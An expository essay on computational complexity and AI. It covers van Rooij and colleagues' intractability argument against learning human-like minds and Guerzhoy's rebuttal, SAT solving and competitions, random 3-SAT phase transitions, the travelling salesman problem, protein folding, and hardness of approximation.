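NP-hard problems arise easily in general-purpose reasoning. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) points out that any language able to express all 3-SAT formulas can encode NP-hard problems. English can express these formulas. For example, a host could require that Ann or Bob come to a party unless Carl does, add a few hundred similar conditions, and ask whether any guest list satisfies them all. Answering every question that someone could ask in English is therefore NP-hard, although this doesn't prevent people from conversing in it.

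A mind that could not state a difficult question would be badly handicapped, so giving up expressive language would be a poor way to avoid the problem. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* keeps the expressive language, but its algorithm, like a SAT solver, is fast only on some inputs. People seem to do something similar, since they can understand the host's question without being able to answer it.

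How much NP-hardness matters in practice depends on where the cases come from. A hardness proof can rely on the worst possible network, set of actions or training data. Patients don't choose their symptoms to make diagnosis difficult, and engineers usually organize their designs so that they can work out what each part does. But someone who designs a code wants the cases to be hard, and some scientific problems may be hard without anyone intending it. A theorem about the whole family doesn't identify which cases are hard, so one has to study the cases themselves.

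### Why "AI-complete" is not a complexity class

AI researchers sometimes call a task *AI-complete* if they think it can't be solved without solving the whole problem of artificial intelligence. Examples include understanding ordinary language or interpreting any photograph as well as a person can. The term, usually credited to Fanya Montalvo, is an analogy with "NP-complete" rather than a mathematical result.

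The analogy between AI-completeness and NP-completeness fails because NP-completeness depends on exact definitions. Cook's proof was possible because SAT has precisely defined inputs and correct answers, whereas "understanding language" has no agreed definition of either, so nothing comparable can be proved about it. No one has proved that the supposedly AI-complete tasks reduce to one another, and calling them AI-complete does not imply that any of them is NP-hard.

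Machine translation was a standard example of an AI-complete task. If it were complete in the way SAT is, a program that solved it could be mechanically adapted to solve all the other AI-complete tasks. Very useful translation programs appeared in the 2010s, and nobody could turn them into general intelligences. That may be because those programs had not really solved translation, but we can't tell without a definition of what counts as solving it.

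## Whether learning a human-like mind from data is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues, defines the task of building a human-like mind from data and gives a proof that it is intractable. This is the most formal recent version of the intractability argument. It covers every possible way of learning from data, whereas Blum and Rivest's theorem covers only one small network. The proof seems to work for the problem as defined, but that problem has very little to do with human behaviour.

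### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Each record pairs a situation with a behaviour, both written as strings of bits, and the situation is n bits long.

From these records, Dr. Ingenia has to produce a program A of at most K bits, where K is the available memory. The program must satisfy

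Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a random situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) contains those a person might show in s. A program that picks behaviours at random has a success rate of |B(s)| / |B|. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them suit each situation, random picks succeed 1% of the time, so a program that succeeds 2% of the time passes. The learning method can even fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of producing such a program doesn't shrink too fast either. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made the test this easy, reasoning that if even passing it is intractable, building a real human-like AI must be at least as hard.

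### The proof

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a size limit k and a source of examples, each a string of n bits labeled 0 or 1. The input is guaranteed to be one where either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which.

A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve this one. We treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K equal to k, run the learning method many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples. If any of them clearly beats a coin toss, we answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, we answer that none does. This works because the learning method will almost certainly beat chance on some run if a perfect program exists, while no program of that size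 can beat chance if none exists. Testing is quick, since about 40,000 fresh examples are enough to distinguish a 51% success rate from a 50% one.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. Both Hirahara's reduction and the one above are randomized, so the theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve NP-complete problems. This assumption is formally a little stronger than P ≠ NP, but the two are equivalent if randomness doesn't let efficient algorithms solve more problems, as most experts think.

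### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the mind may be a kind of computation and that a human-like program may exist, but they claim that nobody can find it in a realistic amount of time. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even a single human capacity such as language or perception.

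The paper calls systems that seem human-like "decoys". It argues that these systems must go wrong in exponentially many situations and fail to meet even the low bar in the definition, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

The paper also makes a more modest point against calling human-level AI inevitable. Knowing that a search will succeed in practice requires a procedure guaranteed to find the object in a realistic time, and nobody has shown that such a procedure exists for human-like AI. This is fair, but people often succeed without a guarantee, as the Wright brothers did.

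### The proof covers any source of data

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Guerzhoy's main objection is that the source of the examples changes partway through the argument. The examples come from human behaviour in the informal description, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample in polynomial time, and the learning method has to work on every such source.

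A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on the strings the reduction gives it. The theorem therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern an efficient program can produce. Theorists have known this, at least in outline, since Leslie Valiant founded the theory of learning in 1984. Guerzhoy compares the paper's inference to declaring a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, without looking at the formula. A polynomial-time algorithm can solve the formula if, for example, each of its clauses has only two terms.

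The same proof would rule out tasks that machines have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if we replace the situations with photographs and the behaviours with labels such as "cat". The proof would then show that machines cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, although neural networks have done this well since 2012.

Guerzhoy's second example is learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A machine can easily learn this for images of any size, but the proof would rule it out too. Because image size is unlimited, the example also addresses a reply that a defender of the proof could make, that ImageNet is a limited task while human situations can be arbitrarily complex.

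The definition's low standard makes the problem worse. Suppose the situation is a passage of English, the behaviour is the next word, and only the word the writer actually chose counts as correct. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a random guess is right one time in 50,000. A program that always guesses "the" is right about one time in 20, however long the passage is. It easily meets the standard, although nobody would call it human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues say their conclusion applies to language, but on this measure a program that always guesses the same word does what they consider intractable.

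### Restrictions that would block the reduction

The examples in the reduction have structure, so pointing out that human behaviour has structure too isn't quite enough to answer the intractability argument. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the proof uses only sources that a computer can sample efficiently. The reduction still works under this restriction, which excludes very little because a computer can efficiently produce strings that no person would.

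The reduction still works under a much stronger restriction. In Hirahara's theorem, when a perfect program exists, the label it gives a string depends only on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. A learner can find such a rule by solving linear equations, and 100n examples are enough for about 99% accuracy. Hirahara notes that finding a rule that fits the examples is easy. It is NP-hard to decide whether the rule can be compressed into a small program.

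The hardness comes from the memory limit. Storing the rule takes about n bits, one for each position in the string. In the hard cases the limit must be lower, because otherwise the learner could store the rule and predict perfectly. Dr. Ingenia therefore has less memory than it takes to describe a single situation.

Real models are nothing like this. The image classifier that van Rooij and colleagues cite as an example of a large model has tens of millions of parameters and takes up far more memory than any photograph it classifies. In their paper, Dr. Ingenia can also buy more memory, which would make all of Hirahara's hard cases easy.

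Without a memory limit, the theorem probably cannot be proved from P ≠ NP alone. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* that a large class of reductions cannot prove it unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapses. Most theorists think such a collapse is very unlikely.

A defender can assume secure cryptography instead. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that, by definition, no efficient method can learn such a function. This gives a stronger theorem than the one in the paper, because extra memory doesn't help. But the hard examples are then essentially encrypted messages, and the defender would still have to show that human behaviour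 resembles them.

The reduction fails if the examples have to come from people. An NP-hardness proof has to encode the formula it translates somewhere in the problem, and this one encodes it in the source of the examples. It can't do that if the source is actual human behaviour.

### Attempts to repair the proof

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is easy to learn, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. But a valid proof that human behaviour is intractable to learn would need a mathematical description of that behaviour, and nobody has one. The paper by van Rooij and colleagues barely defines "human-like". Its formal definition refers only to a set of suitable behaviours for each situation, and those could just as well be the correct labels for photographs.

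One way to repair the argument might be to find a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, so records of their behaviour might include the results of procedures that no efficient method can learn. Guerzhoy replies that the records might also include the intermediate steps people wrote down, which would make learning easier.

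If the records leave out something essential, such as the secret key that a person used to encrypt a message, prediction may be impossible. But people can't predict each other's encrypted messages either, so a human-like AI wouldn't need this ability. It would need to be able to encrypt messages of its own, which is easy.

A repaired proof would also have to account for *inductive biases*, the tendencies that make a learning method better at some patterns than at others. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no method is better than the rest on arbitrary problems, so a method succeeds only when its biases suit the data. Convolutional networks, for example, are easy to train on photographs because their design suits natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find biases good enough for human-level AI, but points out that nobody has proved that we can't.

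Children are some evidence that suitable learning biases exist. They learn to talk from a few years of experience, with brains that evolution has prepared for the task. This counts against the idea that human language is like an encrypted message to every learner, though engineers may not find equally good biases.

### The exchange since 2024

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest repeat that AI systems built in the short term can only be decoys, and cite the 2024 theorem as the reason.

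Guerzhoy has since added a weaker argument in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026). Guerzhoy notes that physical processes on Earth produced creatures that can talk, and argues that if producing such creatures is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. Guerzhoy finds the first option more believable, since some theorists doubt P ≠ NP, and suggests that sceptics who assume P ≠ NP may be begging the question.

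A simpler response is to deny that producing such creatures is intractable, as Guerzhoy's earlier objection would suggest. This doesn't require doubting that P ≠ NP. Evolution also did not learn from records of human behaviour, so its success doesn't conflict with the 2024 theorem.

Other sceptics do not rely on complexity theory. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They also dismiss rising test scores, saying that test questions leak into training data, many tests are badly made, and developers optimize for the tests.

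These are real problems with benchmarks, but they don't explain everything that trained models can do. As of the end of 2026, models hold fluent conversations and write long programs. They also prove new theorems, including some in complexity theory, and leaked answers can't explain those proofs because nobody had proved the theorems before.

This progress refutes the prediction that trained systems will fail to beat chance by even a small margin. The 2024 theorem itself remains true of arbitrary data if its assumption holds. Careful tests may well reveal many differences between models and people, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

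Whether AI helps to explain the human mind is a separate dispute. In a news release from Radboud University, Guest compares AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood them. In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) argue more hopefully that progress in AI lets cognitive scientists study and model more natural behaviour. Guest's comparison could hold even if the intractability argument fails, because a system can predict behaviour well without explaining it.

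### A superintelligence need not be human-like

Even a repaired proof would not rule out superintelligence. It would show that nobody can efficiently learn to imitate people from records of their behaviour, but a superintelligence has to outperform people, which is a different task. A chess program that played exactly like a human grandmaster would be weaker than the programs we already have.

Machines can learn from sources other than human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia's only data are records of what people do, but developers can also let a model attempt a task and reward it when a computer confirms that the answer is correct. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

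## Why problems that are hard in the worst case are often solved

An algorithm would prove P = NP only if it solved every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, but people and machines only have to solve the instances they encounter. SAT is NP-complete, yet chip designers and programmers use SAT solvers every day. In a post that Gwern quotes, Naam includes the travelling salesman problem and some cases of protein folding among his examples of exponentially difficult problems, but computers have done very well on real instances of both.

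### How a SAT solver works

Most modern SAT solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL, a method from the 1990s. The solver guesses the values of some variables and works out what follows. When its guesses lead to a contradiction, it adds a clause that stops it from repeating the mistake. Here is a formula with five variables:

1. not a or not c or d
2. not c or not d or e
3. not a or not d or not e
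4. c or d or e
5. b or c or not d

Suppose the solver first guesses that a is true. Every clause can still hold in more than one way, so no other value is forced. Guessing that b is true forces nothing either. The solver then guesses that c is true and works out which values this forces, a step called propagation. Clause 1 now holds only if d is true, and clause 2 then holds only if e is true. But clause 3 fails when a, d and e are all true.

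The solver now traces the conflict back to its causes. Clause 3 failed because of a, d and e. The value of e came from c and d, and the value of d came from a and c. So a and c are enough to cause the conflict, whatever the value of b. The solver adds a sixth clause, "not a or not c", and jumps back to the point just after it guessed a, which cancels the guess about b. The new clause makes c false. If the solver next guesses that d is true, clause 3 makes e false, clause 5 makes b true, and all the clauses hold.

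Learning the clause saves little work here, but it can save a great deal in a larger formula. Suppose the solver had made 20 irrelevant guesses between a and c. A program that only undid its latest guess after each conflict could reach the same conflict once for every combination of those 20 values, or about a million times. The learned clause prevents these repeats.

If the clauses eventually contradict each other without any guesses, the formula has no solution, and the learned clauses form a proof that a separate program can check.

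### What SAT solvers can do today

Modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses, according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026). A formula with a million variables has 2 to the power of a million possible settings, a number with more than 300,000 digits. These formulas come from tasks such as checking that two circuits compute the same function, verifying software, and finding compatible versions of software packages.

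Some formulas of this size are hard, but many have a lot of structure. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman examined a logistics-planning formula with nearly 7,000 variables. They found 12 variables, with only 4,096 possible settings between them, that let a solver quickly work out all the others once they were set correctly.

The SAT Competition, which researchers hold nearly every year, deliberately collects challenging formulas. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, report that the winner of the main track solved 327 out of 400, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each. The 2026 competition used a different set of formulas. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a news post from a research group in Karlsruhe, gives these results for the winners:

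| 2026 track | Processor cores | Time limit per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

The cloud entry could use five times as much computing per formula as the parallel winner, but it solved only one more formula. Coordinating 800 cores wastes some computing, but the remaining formulas are probably much harder than the ones these programs solved.

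Better use of structure can help more than extra hardware. The parallel winner, Mallob, looks for symmetries, as Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*. If swapping two variables leaves a formula unchanged, a solver that has ruled out one setting doesn't need to try the same setting with those two values swapped. Mallob adds clauses that exclude such duplicates, simplifies the formula, and searches for symmetries again.

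AI has recently improved SAT solvers too. The 2025 competition winner's developers used language models to optimize an existing solver. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that rewrote entire solvers over 70 rounds. The agents started with five solvers from the 2024 competition and received feedback only on that year's formulas. On the 2025 formulas, their three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344, while the official winner solved 334 on the same machines.

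Green and colleagues asked an AI agent to write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas, grouped by common origin. Each solver cost $37 on average, and the researchers tested it on formulas the agent had not seen. The new solvers did better than the best of four recent competition winners on 121 families. Averaged over all families, they improved fivefold on a score that combines speed with a penalty for unsolved formulas.

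The agents found no fundamentally new algorithms. They often recovered the original problem from the formula and solved it in a more suitable way. One family of formulas encodes the question of whether a certain number of rooks can stand on a chessboard without attacking each other. A general solver works through thousands of clauses. The agent noticed that the clauses describe a chessboard, so its specialized solver identifies the board and counts the rows, which is easy.

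These results count against Yampolskiy's claim that if P ≠ NP, improvement on some classes of problems will come from hardware rather than higher intelligence. The specialized solvers ran on the same hardware as the solvers they beat.

The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* puts AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate subcategories, where they cannot win the regular prizes. People still write very good solvers, such as Mallob. Schreiber and colleagues state that no AI tuned its code.

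### Where random formulas become hard

Researchers also test solvers on random formulas, which lack the structure of formulas that come from practical tasks. To make a random 3-SAT formula, they pick three different variables for each clause and put "not" in front of each with probability one half. The formula's difficulty depends strongly on the ratio of clauses to variables.

Each clause rules out one eighth of all settings, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions. With 200 variables, this gives the following averages:

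| Clauses | Clauses per variable | Average number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 854 | 4.27 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1,200 | 6 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At a ratio of 3, there are so many solutions that a solver usually finds one quickly. At 6, there is almost never a solution, and most guesses soon lead to a conflict, so the solver can abandon them early. At 4.27, the average number of solutions is misleading, because about half of the formulas have none and a few have a huge number. A solver at this ratio can make many guesses before it reaches a conflict.

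Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) reported this pattern in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*. Crawford and Auton (1996) then measured it on several million formulas with up to 300 variables in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*. Half of the formulas were satisfiable at 4.55 clauses per variable for 20 variables (91 clauses) and at 4.27 for 200 variables (854 clauses). Difficulty peaked close to these ratios. Even the hardest formulas they found well below these ratios were many times easier than the easiest unsatisfiable formulas near them.

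The easy regions may still contain hard formulas. Gent and Walsh (1994) found that formulas there were usually easy but sometimes extraordinarily hard. However, Crawford and Auton found no extraordinarily hard ones below the halfway point.

As the number of variables grows, the change from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable becomes more abrupt, so researchers call it a *phase transition*. It was long unclear whether the transition settles at a fixed ratio of clauses to variables. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, explains how Carenini and then an OpenAI model proved this year that it does, for clauses of any fixed length. For 3-SAT, a calculation from statistical physics puts the ratio near 4.267. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, proved that it is at most 4.268, but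 the best lower bound is still 3.52.

Random formulas above the transition are easy only compared with those near it. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed and sufficiently high ratio of clauses to variables, random formulas almost always need exponentially long proofs of unsatisfiability if the proofs use CDCL's kind of reasoning. Raising the ratio slows this growth but does not eliminate it. Near the transition, it can take days to prove that a random formula with several hundred variables has no solution, although solvers routinely handle industrial formulas a thousand times larger.

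The number 4.27 applies only to random 3-SAT. Crawford and Auton warn that the ratio of clauses to variables is not a useful measure of how hard a formula is when the formula comes from, for example, a scheduling problem.

### The shortest tour of 85,900 points

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. One instance, pla85900, came from chip manufacturing at Bell Laboratories in the 1980s. Its 85,900 "cities" are places on a chip that a laser had to visit. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits.

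In 2004, Keld Helsgaun used a heuristic program to find a very short tour. Two years later, David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues proved that no tour was shorter. They calculated a lower bound on the length of every possible tour and raised it until it equaled the length of Helsgaun's.

The method gives each pair of cities a variable, which is 1 if the tour goes directly between them and 0 if it doesn't. Every city must have two connections, so its variables add up to 2. If we allow fractions between 0 and 1, finding the shortest solution becomes a *linear program*, a kind of problem that computers can solve efficiently. Every real tour is still allowed, so no tour can be shorter than the shortest fractional solution.

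That solution usually isn't a tour. It may contain half-connections or separate loops. The program then looks for a rule that every real tour obeys and this solution breaks. For example, a tour must cross the boundary of any smaller group of cities at least twice. Adding such rules, called *cutting planes*, raises the lower bound. When new rules no longer help much, the program splits the problem into two cases, one where the tour uses a particular connection and one where it doesn't, and continues with each.

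The proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. It did not shorten the tour, because the heuristic had already found the best one. A manufacturer could have used that tour in 2004 without waiting for the proof.

The method works much less well on some maps. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong constructed instances with only 200 cities on which the same team's program, Concorde, runs for several days, more than a million times longer than it needs for an ordinary instance of that size. The number of cities is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The hard instances that complexity theory allows for do exist, but Hougardy and Zhong had to arrange the cities in a special way to get them.

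### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function usually depends on that shape. In a simplified model, the chain lies on a grid and each amino acid either avoids water or doesn't. The best fold puts the most pairs of water-avoiding amino acids next to each other. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid.

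A real protein could not fold by trying every shape either. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes. Yet many natural proteins fold in less than a second. Folding is not a fast general method for solving NP-hard problems, and a chain that encoded a hard 3-SAT formula would probably get stuck in a shape that was not the best one.

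Natural proteins are an unusual sample of all possible chains, because evolution has selected them. A chain that folds into a different shape each time can't do its job reliably, and misfolded proteins can form clumps that damage cells. Organisms with mutations that cause misfolding tend to leave fewer offspring, so selection favours chains in which partly correct folds lead towards the final shape without many dead ends. Some proteins still need help from other molecules to fold, and some misfold and cause disease.

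AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, uses this history. It learned from many known protein structures, and it compares a new protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. In a 2020 blind test on unpublished structures, its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large.

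AlphaFold doesn't solve the NP-hard problem. It doesn't prove that the structure it predicts has the lowest possible energy, and nobody would expect it to work on arbitrary chains designed to be difficult. It predicts a protein's final structure but doesn't show how the protein folds. It usually gives a single shape, although many proteins switch between several and some have long stretches with no fixed shape. It is also less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and it often fails to predict that a mutation will stop a protein from folding.

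A method that can't predict the shape of every protein chain is still very useful to biologists, who mostly want to know about proteins that exist. Designing new proteins is a harder test, because evolution has not selected them. But designers can choose chains that should fold easily, so they don't need to predict the shape of every chain either.

### Instances without usable structure

A defender of the intractability argument can reply that structure eventually runs out. Crawford and Auton make a version of this point when they suggest that once an algorithm has "squeezed out" all the structure in a problem, what remains is presumably random and requires search. On this view, even a superintelligence that simplified a task as far as possible would be left with the same kind of formula that today's solvers fail on.

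This may be right, but if so, the size of what remains matters more than the size of the original problem. In the logistics formula with nearly 7,000 variables, very little was left once the solver had set the right 12. If a random-looking core of 10,000 variables remained near the phase transition, the solver might never finish.

Some theoretical evidence suggests that the difficulty is real for random formulas with longer clauses. Near the phase transition, solutions almost certainly exist but seem very hard to find. According to *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026), several broad families of algorithms face proven barriers well before the solutions disappear. Nobody has proved this for all polynomial-time algorithms, so a better method might still exist.

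Some useful tasks may be of this kind. The clearest is breaking codes, whose designers make the instances hard on purpose. Another is finding the lowest-energy state of a disordered material, such as a *spin glass*, a magnet in which randomly placed atoms pull their neighbours in conflicting directions. These materials have not evolved to settle easily into that state. But real spin glasses also get stuck in higher-energy states, so predicting how one behaves may not require finding the lowest.

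Searches in mathematics can also be very hard. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to study whether one can color the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same color. They showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. The proof took about two days on 800 processor cores and filled 200 terabytes. The problem had barely enough structure for the solvers to succeed, and similar questions about slightly larger objects could easily be out of reach.

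It is hard to know that an instance has no usable structure, because a solver can miss structure that is there. Green and colleagues give the example of formulas whose conditions each require an odd or even number of certain variables to be true. A CDCL solver may need exponential time to refute these formulas, but treating the conditions as linear equations solves them in polynomial time. Someone who knew only about CDCL might conclude that the formulas had no usable structure.

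In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow writes that we are running out of real-world problems that still need P = NP, and asks what is left apart from breaking codes. He doesn't expect the new 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 to help in practice, and predicts that it will never beat CDCL. The progress he describes has therefore come without an efficient method for the worst case. There are probably exceptions other than codes, such as spin glasses and searches in mathematics.

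## How far approximate answers help

The formal question is about exact answers, but good ones are often enough in practice. Some NP-hard problems become easy when a good answer will do. For others, accepting one barely helps, because guaranteeing even a mediocre answer is also NP-hard. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof, found by one of its models, of a conjecture that extends such limits to a large family of problems.

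### Approximation ratios

An algorithm's *approximation ratio* is the fraction of the best possible value that its answers are guaranteed to reach. If the best selection of goods is worth 1,000 euros, an algorithm with a ratio of 0.9 finds one worth at least 900. When smaller is better, as with the length of a tour, an algorithm with a ratio of 1.5 finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

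Knapsack, the problem of packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, is among the easiest NP-hard problems to approximate. In 1975 Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim found an efficient algorithm that gets as close to the best value as anyone likes. It rounds each item's value down to a multiple of some small unit, then finds the lightest set of items that reaches each possible total. Suppose there are 100 items, each light enough to pack alone, and the unit is a ten-thousandth of the most valuable item's value. Rounding loses at most one unit per item, or 100 units in all, which is 1% of the most valuable item's value and so at most 1% of the best total. The algorithm takes about 100 million steps, and halving the permitted error only doubles that number.

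Clique, the problem of finding a large group of people who are all friends with one another, is among the hardest problems to approximate. Building on work by Johan Håstad, David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that it is NP-hard to tell networks of n people that contain such a group of size n^0.9 from networks with no such group larger than n^0.1. For a million people, those sizes are about 250,000 and 4.

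Timetabling can be nearly as hard to approximate. Suppose three time slots are enough to hold a set of exams without clashes. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, proved that it is NP-hard to find a clash-free timetable even with 100 slots, or with any other fixed number. Earlier proofs covered only up to five slots.

### 3-SAT and the PCP theorem

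For 3-SAT, the natural approximate goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. If every clause has three different variables, a random setting breaks each clause with probability 1/8, so on average it satisfies seven eighths of them. An algorithm can guarantee this much without luck by fixing the variables one at a time and never letting the expected number of satisfied clauses fall. Here is the small formula from earlier:

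(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

A random setting satisfies 3 × 7/8 = 2.625 clauses on average. Either value of a leaves this average unchanged, so we can choose true. Setting b to true would then lower the average to 2.5, while false would raise it to 2.75, so we choose false. Setting c to true satisfies all three clauses.

On a large formula, the method may satisfy only slightly more than seven eighths of the clauses. Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard, even on formulas that have a solution. If a formula has 800 clauses and some setting satisfies them all, choosing each variable by coin toss satisfies 700 on average. An efficient method that always satisfied 88% of the clauses in such formulas, or 704 in this one, would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP.

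Cook's original reduction can't show that approximation is hard. It turns a run of a checking program into a formula, and anyone can write down a correct run on worthless evidence. That run satisfies every clause except those requiring the program to accept, so a setting of the variables can satisfy nearly all the clauses and contain no useful information. To prove that approximation is hard, theorists needed a reduction that turns an unsolvable formula into one where every setting breaks a substantial fraction of the clauses.

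Sanjeev Arora and several others proved the *PCP theorem* in 1992. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". The theorem says that the evidence for a yes answer to any problem in NP can be rewritten in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits, and the number of bits doesn't grow with the length of the evidence. Correct evidence always passes, but if the true answer is no, anything offered as evidence fails at least half of the possible checks.

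Each spot check is a condition on a few bits, so a handful of 3-SAT clauses can express it. If the true answer is no, every setting fails at least half of the checks and therefore breaks a fixed fraction of the clauses. An algorithm that came close enough to satisfying all the clauses could tell a yes from a no. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) describes the result as a threshold beyond which approximation would imply P = NP. Håstad found the exact threshold for 3-SAT, using checks that read only three bits.

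Håstad proved a similar result for equations such as "x + y + z is odd". If all the equations can hold at once, ordinary elimination finds a solution quickly. If only 99% of them can, it is NP-hard to find values guaranteed to satisfy noticeably more than the half that random guessing achieves.

### Max-Cut

The Max-Cut problem is to divide the people in a social network into two groups so that as many pairs of friends as possible are separated. A random split separates half of the pairs on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm that guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum.

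Their algorithm first places each person at a point on a sphere, usually in many dimensions, with friends as far apart as possible. If two friends' points are at an angle θ seen from the centre, their friendship scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 if the points coincide and 1 if they are opposite. A computer can efficiently find positions with almost the highest possible total. Putting the two groups of any real split at opposite poles gives a total equal to the number of friendships cut, so the highest total is never below the size of the best cut.

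The algorithm then slices the sphere in half with a random plane through its centre and makes each half a group. As notes from the University of Toronto explain, the plane separates two points with probability θ/π. Comparing this with the score gives the ratio

(θ/π) ÷ ((1 − cos θ)/2)

which is never below about 0.878. The worst angle is about 134 degrees, where a friendship scores 0.845 but the plane cuts it only 74% of the time.

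For example, if three people are all friends, no split can cut more than two of the three friendships. The algorithm places the people 120 degrees apart, so each friendship scores 0.75 and the total is 2.25. The plane cuts each friendship with probability 2/3, so it cuts two on average, which is the best possible.

The guarantee is better for networks where some split cuts nearly all the friendships. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if the best split cuts all but a small fraction ε of them, the algorithm cuts a fraction of about 1 − (2/π)√ε. When the best split cuts 99%, the algorithm cuts about 94%.

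For decades nobody knew whether a better algorithm could guarantee more than 0.878. The PCP methods showed only that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 0.941, was NP-hard.

### The unique games theorem

A *unique game* is a puzzle about colouring the points of a network. Each link has a rule under which the colour at either end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by picking a colour for one point, following the rules to the rest, and starting again with a different colour if they conflict. With 100 colours, this takes at most 100 attempts on a connected network. But *unique games a three act play* (2010) points out that this method no longer works if some of the rules can fail, because one bad rule can make every later step wrong.

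In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that such puzzles are extremely hard to approximate. If he is right, then with enough colours it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from puzzles where no colouring obeys more than 1%. The same would hold for any other percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

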